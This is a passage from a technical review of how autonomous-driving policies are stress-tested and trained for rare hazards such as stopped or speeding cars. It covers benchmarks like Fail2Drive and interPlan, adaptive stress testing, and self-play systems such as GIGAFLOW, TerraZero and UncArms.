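The construction scenes are a cleaner comparison because both versions contain a construction site. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 with the standard layout and zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in place. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone normally would. The model had apparently learned to avoid cones in a certain arrangement rather than any object that occupies the lane.

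None of the 17 classes contains a vehicle driving far above normal speed, so the test includes no case like the car at 55 m/s.

### What models trained by imitation can show

All seven learned models in Fail2Drive were trained by imitation, to reproduce an expert's recorded driving. Reinforcement learning would instead have let them act and rewarded the results. Gerstenecker and colleagues mention developers' strong claims about the robustness of recent policies trained by reinforcement learning, but the 22.8% drop does not estimate how much those policies would lose, because none of them is among the seven models.

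A policy trained by reinforcement learning might learn to brake for a wider range of obstacles than one trained by imitation, because it usually crashes many times in training and receives a penalty each time, while a model that copies a careful expert may never see a collision. But its penalties come only from the obstacles in its own simulator. If the road there is never blocked completely, it has no more experience of waiting behind a blockage than the imitators do. Fail2Drive can't show which effect is stronger, but its finding that a learned driver can receive an obstacle's exact position and still not brake for it does carry over to reinforcement learning.

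In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) improved SimLingo with further imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. They let the model drive in simulation and had a rule-based expert supply better actions for the moments before and after its mistakes. They then trained the model on about 51,000 of these samples, mixed with its original data. This addresses a known weakness of imitation learning, that small errors carry the vehicle into situations missing from the expert's recordings.

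The new model succeeded in 80% of the fully blocked scenes but only 20% of the wall scenes. Across all unfamiliar routes, the success rate rose from 55% to 63%. The extra training included accidents, construction sites and parked vehicles, but no fully blocked roads. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the model learned more generally to slow down when something obstructs its path.

That habit also hurt the new model's performance in scenes with a harmless distraction, where its harmonic mean was 80.7, compared with 86.8 for SimLingo. When a construction site stood beside the road, outside the vehicle's path, the new model succeeded in only 60% of runs, compared with 100% on the matching routes without one. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. The figures for single classes are rough. There are only five wall scenes, for example, so one scene changes the success rate by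 20 percentage points.

### Rare scenes without a familiar twin

After their search of the recordings had turned up so little, Hallgarten and colleagues built rare scenes themselves. Their test, interPlan, starts from recorded nuPlan scenes and adds vehicles, traffic cones or pedestrians, or changes the destination. It has 80 scenes, ten of each type:

- passing a construction zone
- passing an accident site
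- reacting to a pedestrian who steps into the road
- edging around a parked vehicle
- overtaking a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane
- changing lanes in light, medium or dense traffic (three types)

The accident sites are the closest match to the stopped car on the highway. The crashed vehicles partly overlap, which almost never occurs in recordings, and the planner has to infer that they won't drive off.

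Hallgarten and colleagues tested five planners that had learned from recordings and three with hand-written rules. PDM-Closed did best on uncommon scenes, but it scored only 42 out of 100, compared with 92 on common ones. GameFormer, a learned planner, fell from 75 to 11. At accident sites, seven of the eight planners scored zero and the other scored 18. When the task was to overtake a parked vehicle, six scored zero and the best scored 9.

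A planner can score zero in interPlan without crashing if it stops in front of the obstacle and stays there, as PDM-Closed did in one of the accident scenes. In the highway test, stopping behind the stationary car counted as success.

PDM-Closed also follows fixed rules, so its score can't have dropped because the scenes differed from training data. It can't change lanes, which many of the rare scenes require and the common ones rarely do. Without matched pairs, a lower total score doesn't show whether the cause is a missing ability, a harder task or a stricter scoring rule.

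*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses the same software for a second set of 80 scenes, called InterPlan-LongTail. The set combines ten base scenes with eight types of interaction, so a tester can compare interactions that start from the same scene.

### Reinforcement learning policies in unfamiliar towns

Testing in a new town is a common way to measure how well a reinforcement learning policy generalises. Huang and colleagues trained their three policies only in CARLA's Town 2 and tested them in four other towns. The policies differ mainly in their reward. ChatScene-PPO has a hand-written reward for smooth driving. VLM-RL gets its reward from a model that compares images of the traffic with descriptions of safe and dangerous scenes, and DriveVLM-RL adds a second model that assesses moving hazards. Neither model runs while the finished policy drives.

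| Town | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 2 (training) | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Town 1 | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| Town 3 | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Town 4 | 10% | 17% | 7% |
| Town 5 | 7% | 0% | 3% |
| Mean of the four new towns | 14.3% | 6.8% | 5.8% |

DriveVLM-RL had the highest success rate in the town where it was trained and the lowest in the new towns. Its average impact speed in the new towns was 4.9 km/h, compared with about 11 km/h for each of the other policies.

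DriveVLM-RL failed to arrive in 94% of its drives in new towns but averaged only 0.29 collisions per drive, so most of the failures were not collisions. A drive also ended if the vehicle strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane. The new towns included a highway and a multi-level road network, so the unfamiliar roads were probably a larger problem than the unfamiliar traffic.

A second study found a very different pattern. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiDrive*, compared seven methods of offline reinforcement learning. All the training recordings came from Town 3, and 80% of them showed an expert driving. Each policy then drove 100 test runs there and 100 in Town 5. These are the results with 60 other vehicles:

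| Method | Success in Town 3 | Success in Town 5 | Average distance in Town 3 | Average distance in Town 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 85% | 81% | 254 m | 283 m |
| Diffusion-QL | 77% | 66% | 222 m | 199 m |
| CQL | 74% | 70% | 245 m | 145 m |
| TD3-BC | 72% | 35% | 238 m | 251 m |
| IQL | 33% | 58% | 237 m | 264 m |
| OptiDICE | 17% | 7% | 113 m | 78 m |
| QGPO | 9% | 49% | 103 m | 58 m |

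The average success rate was 52% in both towns, but TD3-BC's rate fell by more than half, while IQL and QGPO made large gains. Town 5 may have been easier for some of these policies, a difference that a matched pair would have controlled for.

Success rates also depend on how success is defined. In this study, a run succeeded if the vehicle neither crashed nor left the road within 1,000 time steps. QGPO had a higher success rate in Town 5 but drove only 58 metres on average, so it may have avoided crashes largely by hardly moving. Huang and colleagues required the vehicle to reach its destination. VLM-RM, one of the other policies they tested, averaged 0.08 km/h in Town 2 and never collided, but its success rate was 0%. Judged by collision rate alone, it would have looked like the safest policy in their study.

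These two studies show that reinforcement learning policies can do much worse in a new town, but how much worse varies greatly with the method and the measure. Neither tested the policies with broken-down or speeding cars.

### Searching for the likeliest crash

All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the scene first. *Adaptive stress testing* leaves that to a search program. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to a system that prevents aircraft from colliding, and Koren and colleagues adapted it to cars. The program controls everything in the simulation that would otherwise be random, and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure:

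$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the program chooses for the surroundings at step $t$, $p$ is the probability of that action under a model of normal traffic, and $E$ is the set of failures, such as all collisions. The search is a reinforcement learning problem in which the program learns to control the surroundings, and the vehicle's policy is part of the environment.

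Koren and colleagues tested a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The program controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensor readings. Its reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -10000 - 1000 \times \text{distance} & \text{if time runs out without one} \\ -\log\big(1 + M(a_t)\big) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

The distance is measured from the car to the nearest pedestrian, so a near miss receives a smaller penalty than a wide one. $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the chosen action and the expected one, used as a proxy for how improbable the action is.

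The penalty is an imperfect substitute for probability. Ten slightly unusual actions with $M = 1$ incur a total penalty of 6.9 points, while a single extreme action with $M = 10$ incurs only 2.4. Yet under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assume for the pedestrians, the ten mild actions are far more probable than one extreme action among nine ordinary ones. The search can therefore select a sudden, implausible movement over a gradual, more likely one.

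The program found a collision in all three versions of the scene. Deep reinforcement learning needed about a million simulator steps or fewer each time, while Monte Carlo tree search, an older method, needed between 1.85 million and 1.6 billion.

Only one of the three collisions revealed a fault in the car, which did not respond to a pedestrian walking almost normally towards the crossing until the pedestrian was on the road. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian. The car followed hand-written rules, so these results demonstrate the search method but are not evidence of a weakness in learned policies.

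Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe this as a general problem. The search tends to find crashes no driver could have avoided, and keeps finding the same kinds. They added knowledge about driving to the search's reward and found a wider range of failures. Lee offers another remedy, a version of the search that looks for cases where one system fails and another does not. For the highway truck, this version could look for scenes in which the learned policy crashes but an ordinary adaptive cruise controller stops in time.

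The result also depends on the model of normal traffic. With SUMO's default settings, a car at 55 m/s is so improbable that a search for the likeliest crash would rank almost anything else above it. A stationary car would not appear at all unless the tester gave the program a way to stop one. For these hazards, someone first has to estimate how often cars break down or speed on real roads.

### Searching for plausible crashes of DQN policies

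Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, ran a search against two highway policies trained with DQN. They did not look for the likeliest crash but for crashes that the policy should have been able to avoid. The search had two stages:

1. A second DQN learned to drive another car so as to cause a collision. It earned 30 points for a *valid* collision and lost points for an unfair one, such as cutting in too close.
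2. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, varied the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. It replayed the other car's recorded actions while the tested policy continued to react.

A collision was valid only if the other car had left a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. For two cars in the same lane, that distance was

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2\,v_f + 5$$

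where $v_f$ is the speed of the following car and $v_l$ that of the car ahead, in m/s. Both cars can brake at 5 m/s², and the follower reacts after 0.2 seconds. At 25 m/s each, the safe distance is 10 metres. This is a demanding standard. A policy that decides once per second, like the highway truck's, may need up to a full second to react, and the formula would then give 30 metres.

With a budget of 4,000 test runs, the search found roughly 200 distinct valid failures for each policy, 60 to 70% more than with the first stage alone. Humeniuk and colleagues grouped the failures into about 12 patterns per policy. In one, the policy failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. In others, it moved into a lane too close in front of another car, which then hit it from behind. The highway DQN policy made much the same mistakes with the stationary car and the speeding one.

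But the cars in this search started at 20 to 29 m/s, so it provoked failures without a stationary or extremely fast car. The two policies may have driven poorly in general. They had trained for 8,000 steps, compared with five million for Hoel and colleagues' highway policies, and in a much simpler two-dimensional simulator.

The search concentrates on whatever makes the policy crash, so 200 failures in 4,000 runs does not mean that the policy would crash in 5% of ordinary drives. To estimate the crash rate in ordinary driving, a tester would have to know how often each of the 12 patterns arises in real traffic.

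### Crashes with stationary vehicles on real roads

Official records show that vehicles with automated functions have hit stationary vehicles. In August 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, after identifying eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas struck vehicles where emergency services were working. By the time it expanded the investigation in June 2022, the agency had analysed sixteen such crashes, including some with road maintenance vehicles. These records do not show a failure of reinforcement learning, because Autopilot requires a human driver to supervise it at all times and the agency did not trace the crashes to a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

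## Training on a wider range of traffic

The most direct way to fix the highway truck's failures is to add stopped and speeding cars to its simulator, SUMO. A designer could stop a car in the truck's lane in some training runs, and let desired speeds go up to 55 m/s. The truck would then crash in training and learn from the crashes. This may fix the two failures that Hoel and colleagues found, but it doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of. It may not help with a known hazard either, if the truck encounters it too rarely in training.

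### Adding a hazard and making it count

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi, adds sudden braking to its simulated traffic because the car ahead rarely brakes suddenly in the recorded traffic that the simulator starts from. At the start of each run, the simulator marks about 3% of the vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle. Every fifth of a second, a marked vehicle has a 5% chance of braking at up to 10 m/s² until it stops. The average wait is four seconds, so nearly every marked vehicle brakes at some point in a 22-second run.

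After stopping, the vehicle goes back to driving normally. This addition therefore lets the policy practise emergency stops behind a car that soon moves off, but not behind one that stays stopped. A designer can easily overlook such a difference, much as the training of the Fail2Drive models left out fully blocked roads.

How often the hazard appears in training also matters. Suppose a designer puts a stationary car into 1% of the highway runs, and the truck spends ten of a run's 100 seconds dealing with it. One stored experience in a thousand then involves the car. With 32 experiences per batch, as in the highway study, only about 3% of the updates include any of these experiences. If the car appears in 20% of the runs, about half of the updates do. But a truck trained in such traffic might brake needlessly on an ordinary highway.

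The designer can instead keep the same traffic and change which experiences the network trains on. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) discards up to 80% of its simulated driving and keeps the samples with a large positive or negative *advantage*. The advantage measures how much better or worse an action turned out than the policy's value estimate predicted. Driving straight on between two junctions usually turns out as predicted, so the filter removes most of it. If encounters with a stopped car made up 0.1% of the samples, and the filter kept all of them while discarding 80% of the total, their share would rise to 0.5%.

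Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, draw stretches of driving at random, but favour those with large advantages. The probability of drawing stretch $i$ is

$$p_i \propto \Big(\sum_t |\hat A_{i,t}|\Big)^{0.85}$$

where $\hat A_{i,t}$ is the estimated advantage at step $t$. A stretch with 100 times the total advantage of another is about 50 times as likely to enter a batch. To limit the bias this causes, they multiply each stretch's effect on the weights by $(N p_i)^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of stretches and $\beta$ rises from 0.85 to about 0.98 during training.

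This correction cancels most of the extra influence. At the start of training, the surprising stretch counts on average 1.8 times as much as it would under equal sampling, and by the end only 1.1 times as much. The main benefit is that the network learns from the stretch in many small steps instead of a few large ones, which reduces the noise that Liu and Feng describe.

Both methods can only select from situations the simulator has produced, so they cannot favour examples of a car stopped in the truck's lane if no car ever stops there.

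### Randomising the simulator's settings

*Domain randomisation* draws settings at random for each run or each vehicle, so that the policy trains on a range of values. The highway study did this on a small scale with the cars' desired speeds. Wu and colleagues randomise much more, including the number and size of the vehicles. For each vehicle, they also draw four coefficients between 0.5 and 1.5 that scale its throttle response, steering, maximum acceleration and top speed.

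Randomisation during training can prepare a policy for vehicle dynamics that differ from those it trained on. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu in Estonia and tested them in CARLA, where a car responds differently to its controls. During training, they multiplied every steering and acceleration command by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, which the policy could not observe. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

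Wu and colleagues argue that randomisation also explains why their policies transfer well to new cities. A policy they trained on five artificial towns scored almost as well as those trained on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. Another, trained only on maps of US cities, drove as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as one whose training included Singapore. These results show that the choice of maps mattered little, but they can't show that randomisation is the reason, because all the policies used the same randomisation. Testing that would require a policy trained without it.

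Designers set these ranges by guessing what the policy will encounter. In TerraZero, vehicles have top speeds between 10 and 30 m/s, so a car at 55 m/s would be at least as unfamiliar to a policy trained there as it was to the highway truck's policy.

### Self-play

In the highway study, the policy learned but the surrounding cars always followed SUMO's rules. *Self-play* lets copies of the policy drive the other vehicles as well. In GIGAFLOW, the simulator that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues built at Apple, training goes roughly as follows:

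1. Place up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at random on a map, and give each one a destination.
2. Draw each one's physical abilities and reward weights at random. Some lose a lot for a collision or a red light, and others lose little.
3. Let one shared network choose an action for each of them, based on its own surroundings, abilities and reward weights.
4. Move everyone forward and calculate a separate reward for each.
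5. Update the network with the experience of all of them, then continue with the new version in control of everyone.

The update uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which directly raises or lowers the probability of each action instead of picking the highest Q-value. Every vehicle drives with the latest network, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves, and nobody has to write rules for the other drivers.

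The random reward weights produce some bad drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe many cautious drivers, some that tend to run red lights and a rare few that are willing to drive against traffic. The network receives the weights of the vehicle it is currently controlling but not those of the others, so it has no direct information about which of them are reckless. In Sisask and colleagues' own version, where the collision weight varied from 0 to 1, at least one of the two vehicles had a weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected for randomly chosen pairs.

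Even a reckless copy of the policy gains little by behaving like a broken-down car. In the study by Sisask and colleagues, a vehicle earns reward for reaching waypoints and for moving at 2.5 m/s or more, so it would earn neither reward while stopped in its lane. Clumsy copies presumably block the road early in training, but they become rarer as the policy improves, and PPO trains only on recent driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that ordinary traffic makes up a growing share of their data, so they filter it. Copies also can't drive faster than the simulator allows.

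Stopped vehicles still occur in self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues saw gridlocks, and vehicles making multi-point turns to get around accidents. They also place immobile vehicles in the simulation as obstacles. Self-play alone often produces drivers who compete for the same gap, but it rarely produces vehicles that have stopped driving altogether.

### What GIGAFLOW achieved

A full GIGAFLOW training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The policy has six million parameters and trains without human driving data. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one such policy in CARLA, on nuPlan and on recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo. The policy beat the best earlier system on each test, even though each of those systems had been built for the test in question.

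The policy also averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over three million kilometres, between incidents in simulation. Copies of the policy drove the surrounding vehicles in that test, so the figure applies to the kind of traffic it had trained in.

The 187 collisions in the Waymo test's 44,097 scenes are more informative. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each one. They attribute 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic, such as swerving into the ego vehicle, and 41.7% to scenes that began with a collision already under way. They consider only the other five avoidable and the policy's fault. One of these happened while the policy was trying to avoid a car approaching fast from behind. This is the closest case to the highway study's speeding car, but one collision can't show how often the policy handles such a car well.

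They also built a scene in which a fixed obstruction forces several highway lanes to merge into one, and used it to track the policy's development during training. The scene tests whether vehicles can take turns at a bottleneck more than whether a vehicle brakes in time for a lone stopped car.

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce these results with far less training and networks a tenth of the size. Their policies trained among parked vehicles, with up to 48 near the side of the road in each scene. In CARLA, the policies still left the planned route in 45% of scenarios, apparently often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. They also got stuck facing an oncoming car when both had braked and neither would give way. In 14% of the 56 failures the researchers examined on the Waymo recordings, the policy hit a vehicle that had braked ahead of the ego vehicle or had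 come from the side and braked.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policies rely too heavily on others to cooperate, which makes sense for a network that has mostly driven among copies of itself. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes how pure self-play can also produce driving conventions that work well among the copies but are incompatible with people. These weaknesses also matter around a broken-down car, which cannot cooperate. GIGAFLOW itself did much better in the same tests, and longer training or a larger network might remove some of the weaknesses.

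### TerraZero's crashed vehicles

*SHRED* (2026) points out that all of GIGAFLOW's road users share one motion model and get their destinations in the same way, so their variety comes mainly from the random settings. Wu and colleagues make a similar criticism and add the missing situations by hand. Their simulator, TerraZero, places parked vehicles, roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians and groups of crashed vehicles among the copies of the policy. The crashed vehicles are arranged in rear-end chains, T-shaped collisions and two other layouts. Some other cars follow hand-written rules and drive timidly or assertively.

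The policy then drove in two nuPlan tests, both scored from 0 to 100. Val14 contains common traffic situations, and interPlan contains rare ones. PDM-Closed and SPDM are rule-based planners that compare several possible paths at each step.

| Planner | Val14 | InterPlan, 80 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.13 | 42 |
| SPDM, 15 paths | 92.28 | 42.00 |
| SPDM, 60 paths | 91.60 | 63.66 |
| GIGAFLOW | 93.8 | – |
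| TerraZero | 94.19 | 70.87 |

The best earlier policy without a rule-based planner scored 42.1 on interPlan. On a larger set of 335 rare scenes, TerraZero scored 71.31 and the next best planner scored 61.82. TerraZero lost points there mostly for slow progress, scoring 67.1 for progress along the route but 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions.

These large gains are good evidence that a learned policy can handle rare scenes after practising similar ones. Wu and colleagues say that the interPlan scenes resemble those in training, so the result supports the direct repair, carried out on a large scale, but doesn't show how the policy would deal with a hazard missing from its simulator. They also compare their whole system with other planners, not with a version trained without crashed vehicles, which leaves it unclear how much adding those vehicles contributed.

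The policy receives information only about vehicles within 50 metres, which would be a problem on a highway no matter how much it had trained with stopped or speeding cars. A car at 25 m/s would have to brake at 6.25 m/s² to stop within that distance, which is more than the highway truck can do. A car closing from behind at 30 m/s would cover the 50 metres in 1.7 seconds.

### Letting uncertainty choose the training

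Random settings waste much of the training on situations the policy already handles well. Hoel proposes using the policy's uncertainty to direct training towards unfamiliar situations. For the highway truck, a designer could generate many scenes with random speeds and positions, measure $c_v$ in each, and train more on those with the highest values.

*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* tests a related method, UncArms, which uses some of the vehicles to create scenes rather than selecting them. Half of the 32 vehicles in each scene are *probing* vehicles, which earn extra reward for making their neighbours more uncertain. The other half are *neutral* and just try to drive well. One network controls both kinds, with a number as input to indicate each vehicle's role.

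UncArms measures uncertainty with *dropout*. It runs the same observation through the network five times and switches off a different random part each time. Training makes the network give similar answers with different parts missing, but mainly in situations like those it has practised. The spread of the answers therefore serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, much like disagreement in an ensemble but with only one network to train. The uncertainty of a vehicle is

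$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(V_k - \bar V)^2} \;+\; H\Big[\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\pi_k\Big] - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}H[\pi_k]$$

Here $V_k$ is the value of the situation according to pass $k$, $\bar V$ is the mean of the five values, and $\pi_k$ is the set of probabilities that pass $k$ gives to the possible actions. The entropy $H$ is high when the probabilities are evenly spread and zero when one action is certain.

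The square root measures how much the passes differ in their estimates of how good the situation is, and the rest measures how much they differ in the probabilities they give each action. If all five passes give braking and accelerating a 50% chance each, the rest is zero because the probabilities are the same in every pass. If three passes give braking a 100% chance and two give accelerating a 100% chance, it is 0.67.

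At each step, probing vehicle $i$ receives the average change in uncertainty of its three nearest neighbours, the set $N_i$:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \in N_i}\big(U_j(t) - U_j(t-1)\big)$$

If the uncertainty of two neighbours rises by 0.20 and 0.10 and that of the third falls by 0.03, the reward is the average change, 0.09. If the reward were based on the level of uncertainty instead, a probing vehicle could collect it by staying near cars that were already uncertain. As the neutral vehicles learn to handle one behaviour, it raises their uncertainty less, and the probing vehicles have to find another.

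Training lasts 1.5 billion steps. For the first half, all vehicles learn only to drive. The probing reward then increases gradually over 250 million steps and stays at full strength for the last 500 million. In the tests, the policy always plays the neutral role and doesn't need to measure its uncertainty.

### Better scores without fewer collisions

The UncArms study trained its policies on Waymo recordings and tested them on other scenes from the same dataset. It then tested them, with no further training, on nuPlan and on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded traffic. The figures are averages over four training runs.

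| Test | Measure | UncArms | Ordinary self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Score | 99.41% | 99.29% |
| Waymo | Collisions | 2.25% | 1.92% |
| nuPlan | Score | 99.12% | 97.97% |
| nuPlan | Collisions | 9.53% | 9.61% |
| Argoverse 2 | Score | 82.39% | 78.03% |
| Argoverse 2 | Collisions | 9.84% | 9.66% |

UncArms had the higher score in all three tests, with the largest gains on the two unfamiliar datasets. But its collision rate was about a sixth higher on Waymo, slightly higher on Argoverse 2 and practically the same on nuPlan. The gains came mainly from reaching the destination more often, which is useful but doesn't help a truck avoid hitting a stopped car.

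The score is also hard to interpret. According to the paper, a vehicle succeeds only if it reaches its goal without a collision. If 9.53% of the vehicles on nuPlan collided, at most 90.47% could have succeeded, yet the score is 99.12%. Collisions must have been counted differently for the two figures, so the score is not the share of collision-free drives. The collision rates on nuPlan and Argoverse 2 also have a drawback, because the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not react to the ego vehicle.

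Further tests suggest that the probing itself helped. Adding dropout without probing vehicles lowered the Waymo score from 99.29% to 98.50%, and adding the probing reward raised it above 99.29%. Two methods that encourage variety without targeting uncertainty scored 97.16% and 95.67% on nuPlan, both below ordinary self-play.

A small imitation of GIGAFLOW with randomised reward weights scored only 91.82%. This is weak evidence about GIGAFLOW itself, which trains for over a trillion steps.

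The evidence for directing training by uncertainty is that the failure rate was 14.8 times as high in the most uncertain tenth of the Waymo drives as in the least uncertain tenth. Failure rates predicted from uncertainty, using a simple conversion, were off by an average of 1.4 percentage points. But these drives came from the same dataset as the training drives, so uncertainty may predict failure less well for a vehicle unlike any in that dataset.

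The method can also miss failures that its uncertainty measure doesn't detect. If the five passes agree on a wrong action, a probing vehicle gets no reward for causing that situation and so isn't trained to repeat it. A probing vehicle might learn that stopping in its lane makes the policy driving the car behind uncertain, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. UncArms gives Hoel's proposal some support, but it uses dropout instead of his ensemble and doesn't show that the method would find the highway truck's two failures.

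### Self-play compared with a single learning vehicle

UncArms improves on ordinary self-play but does not show whether self-play is better than training one vehicle among rule-based traffic. *DriveZero* compared the two. In its standard version, the policy controls only the ego vehicle, while other vehicles replay recordings or follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. In the self-play version, the policy also controls up to ten of the other vehicles.

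| Training | Mean score in six nuPlan tests |
|---|---|
| One learning vehicle | 93.01 |
| Self-play | 93.11 |
| Self-play with three added disturbances | 92.29 |

Self-play did better in three of the six tests and worse in the other three, and *DriveZero* concludes that it brings no consistent advantage. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the self-play policy trained for twice as many updates but with a quarter as many simulated scenes at a time.

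The report suggests that nuPlan can't show the benefit because its traffic follows simple rules or recordings. A policy that had learned to negotiate with responsive drivers would gain little there. Xiaomi uses the self-play version for real-world driving, so its engineers evidently expect it to help, but the nuPlan scores don't show whether it does.

The last row of the table is more relevant to rare hazards. The three disturbances were sudden braking by vehicles ahead, random errors in the vehicle's dynamics, and gaps in the policy's record of recent movements. Together they lowered the mean score by 0.8 points. The study added all three at once, and handling emergency stops well adds little to the score on a test that contains few of them, so the drop is weak evidence that practising emergency stops makes a policy worse.

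### What an average score can hide

TerraZero, the UncArms study and *DriveZero* report no separate result for a stationary vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane or for one driving far above normal speed. InterPlan's ten accident sites come closest, but Wu and colleagues give only the average over all 80 scenes. A policy that scored zero at every accident site could still average 70.87 if it averaged 81 across the other 70 scenes.

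Rare failures are even easier to miss in tests on ordinary traffic. TerraZero beat GIGAFLOW by 0.39 points on Val14, which has 1,118 scenes. A policy that crashed into a stopped car in four of them would lose at most 0.36 points, and could make up for it by driving slightly faster or more smoothly in other scenes.

An average score can also fall when a policy becomes safer in one respect. In another experiment, *DriveZero* added to its training a penalty for running red lights. The share of scenes in which the policy ran a red light that the human driver had obeyed fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by between 1.2 and 3.1 points. The nuPlan score doesn't count red-light violations, so it reflected the downsides of the extra caution but not the drop in violations.

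Most of these policies also receive the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead trains a policy by self-play from simulated camera views, and *DriveZero* uses its finished policy to teach a second, camera-based policy. Practice with stopped cars helps a camera-based policy only if the policy recognises a stopped car early enough to brake.
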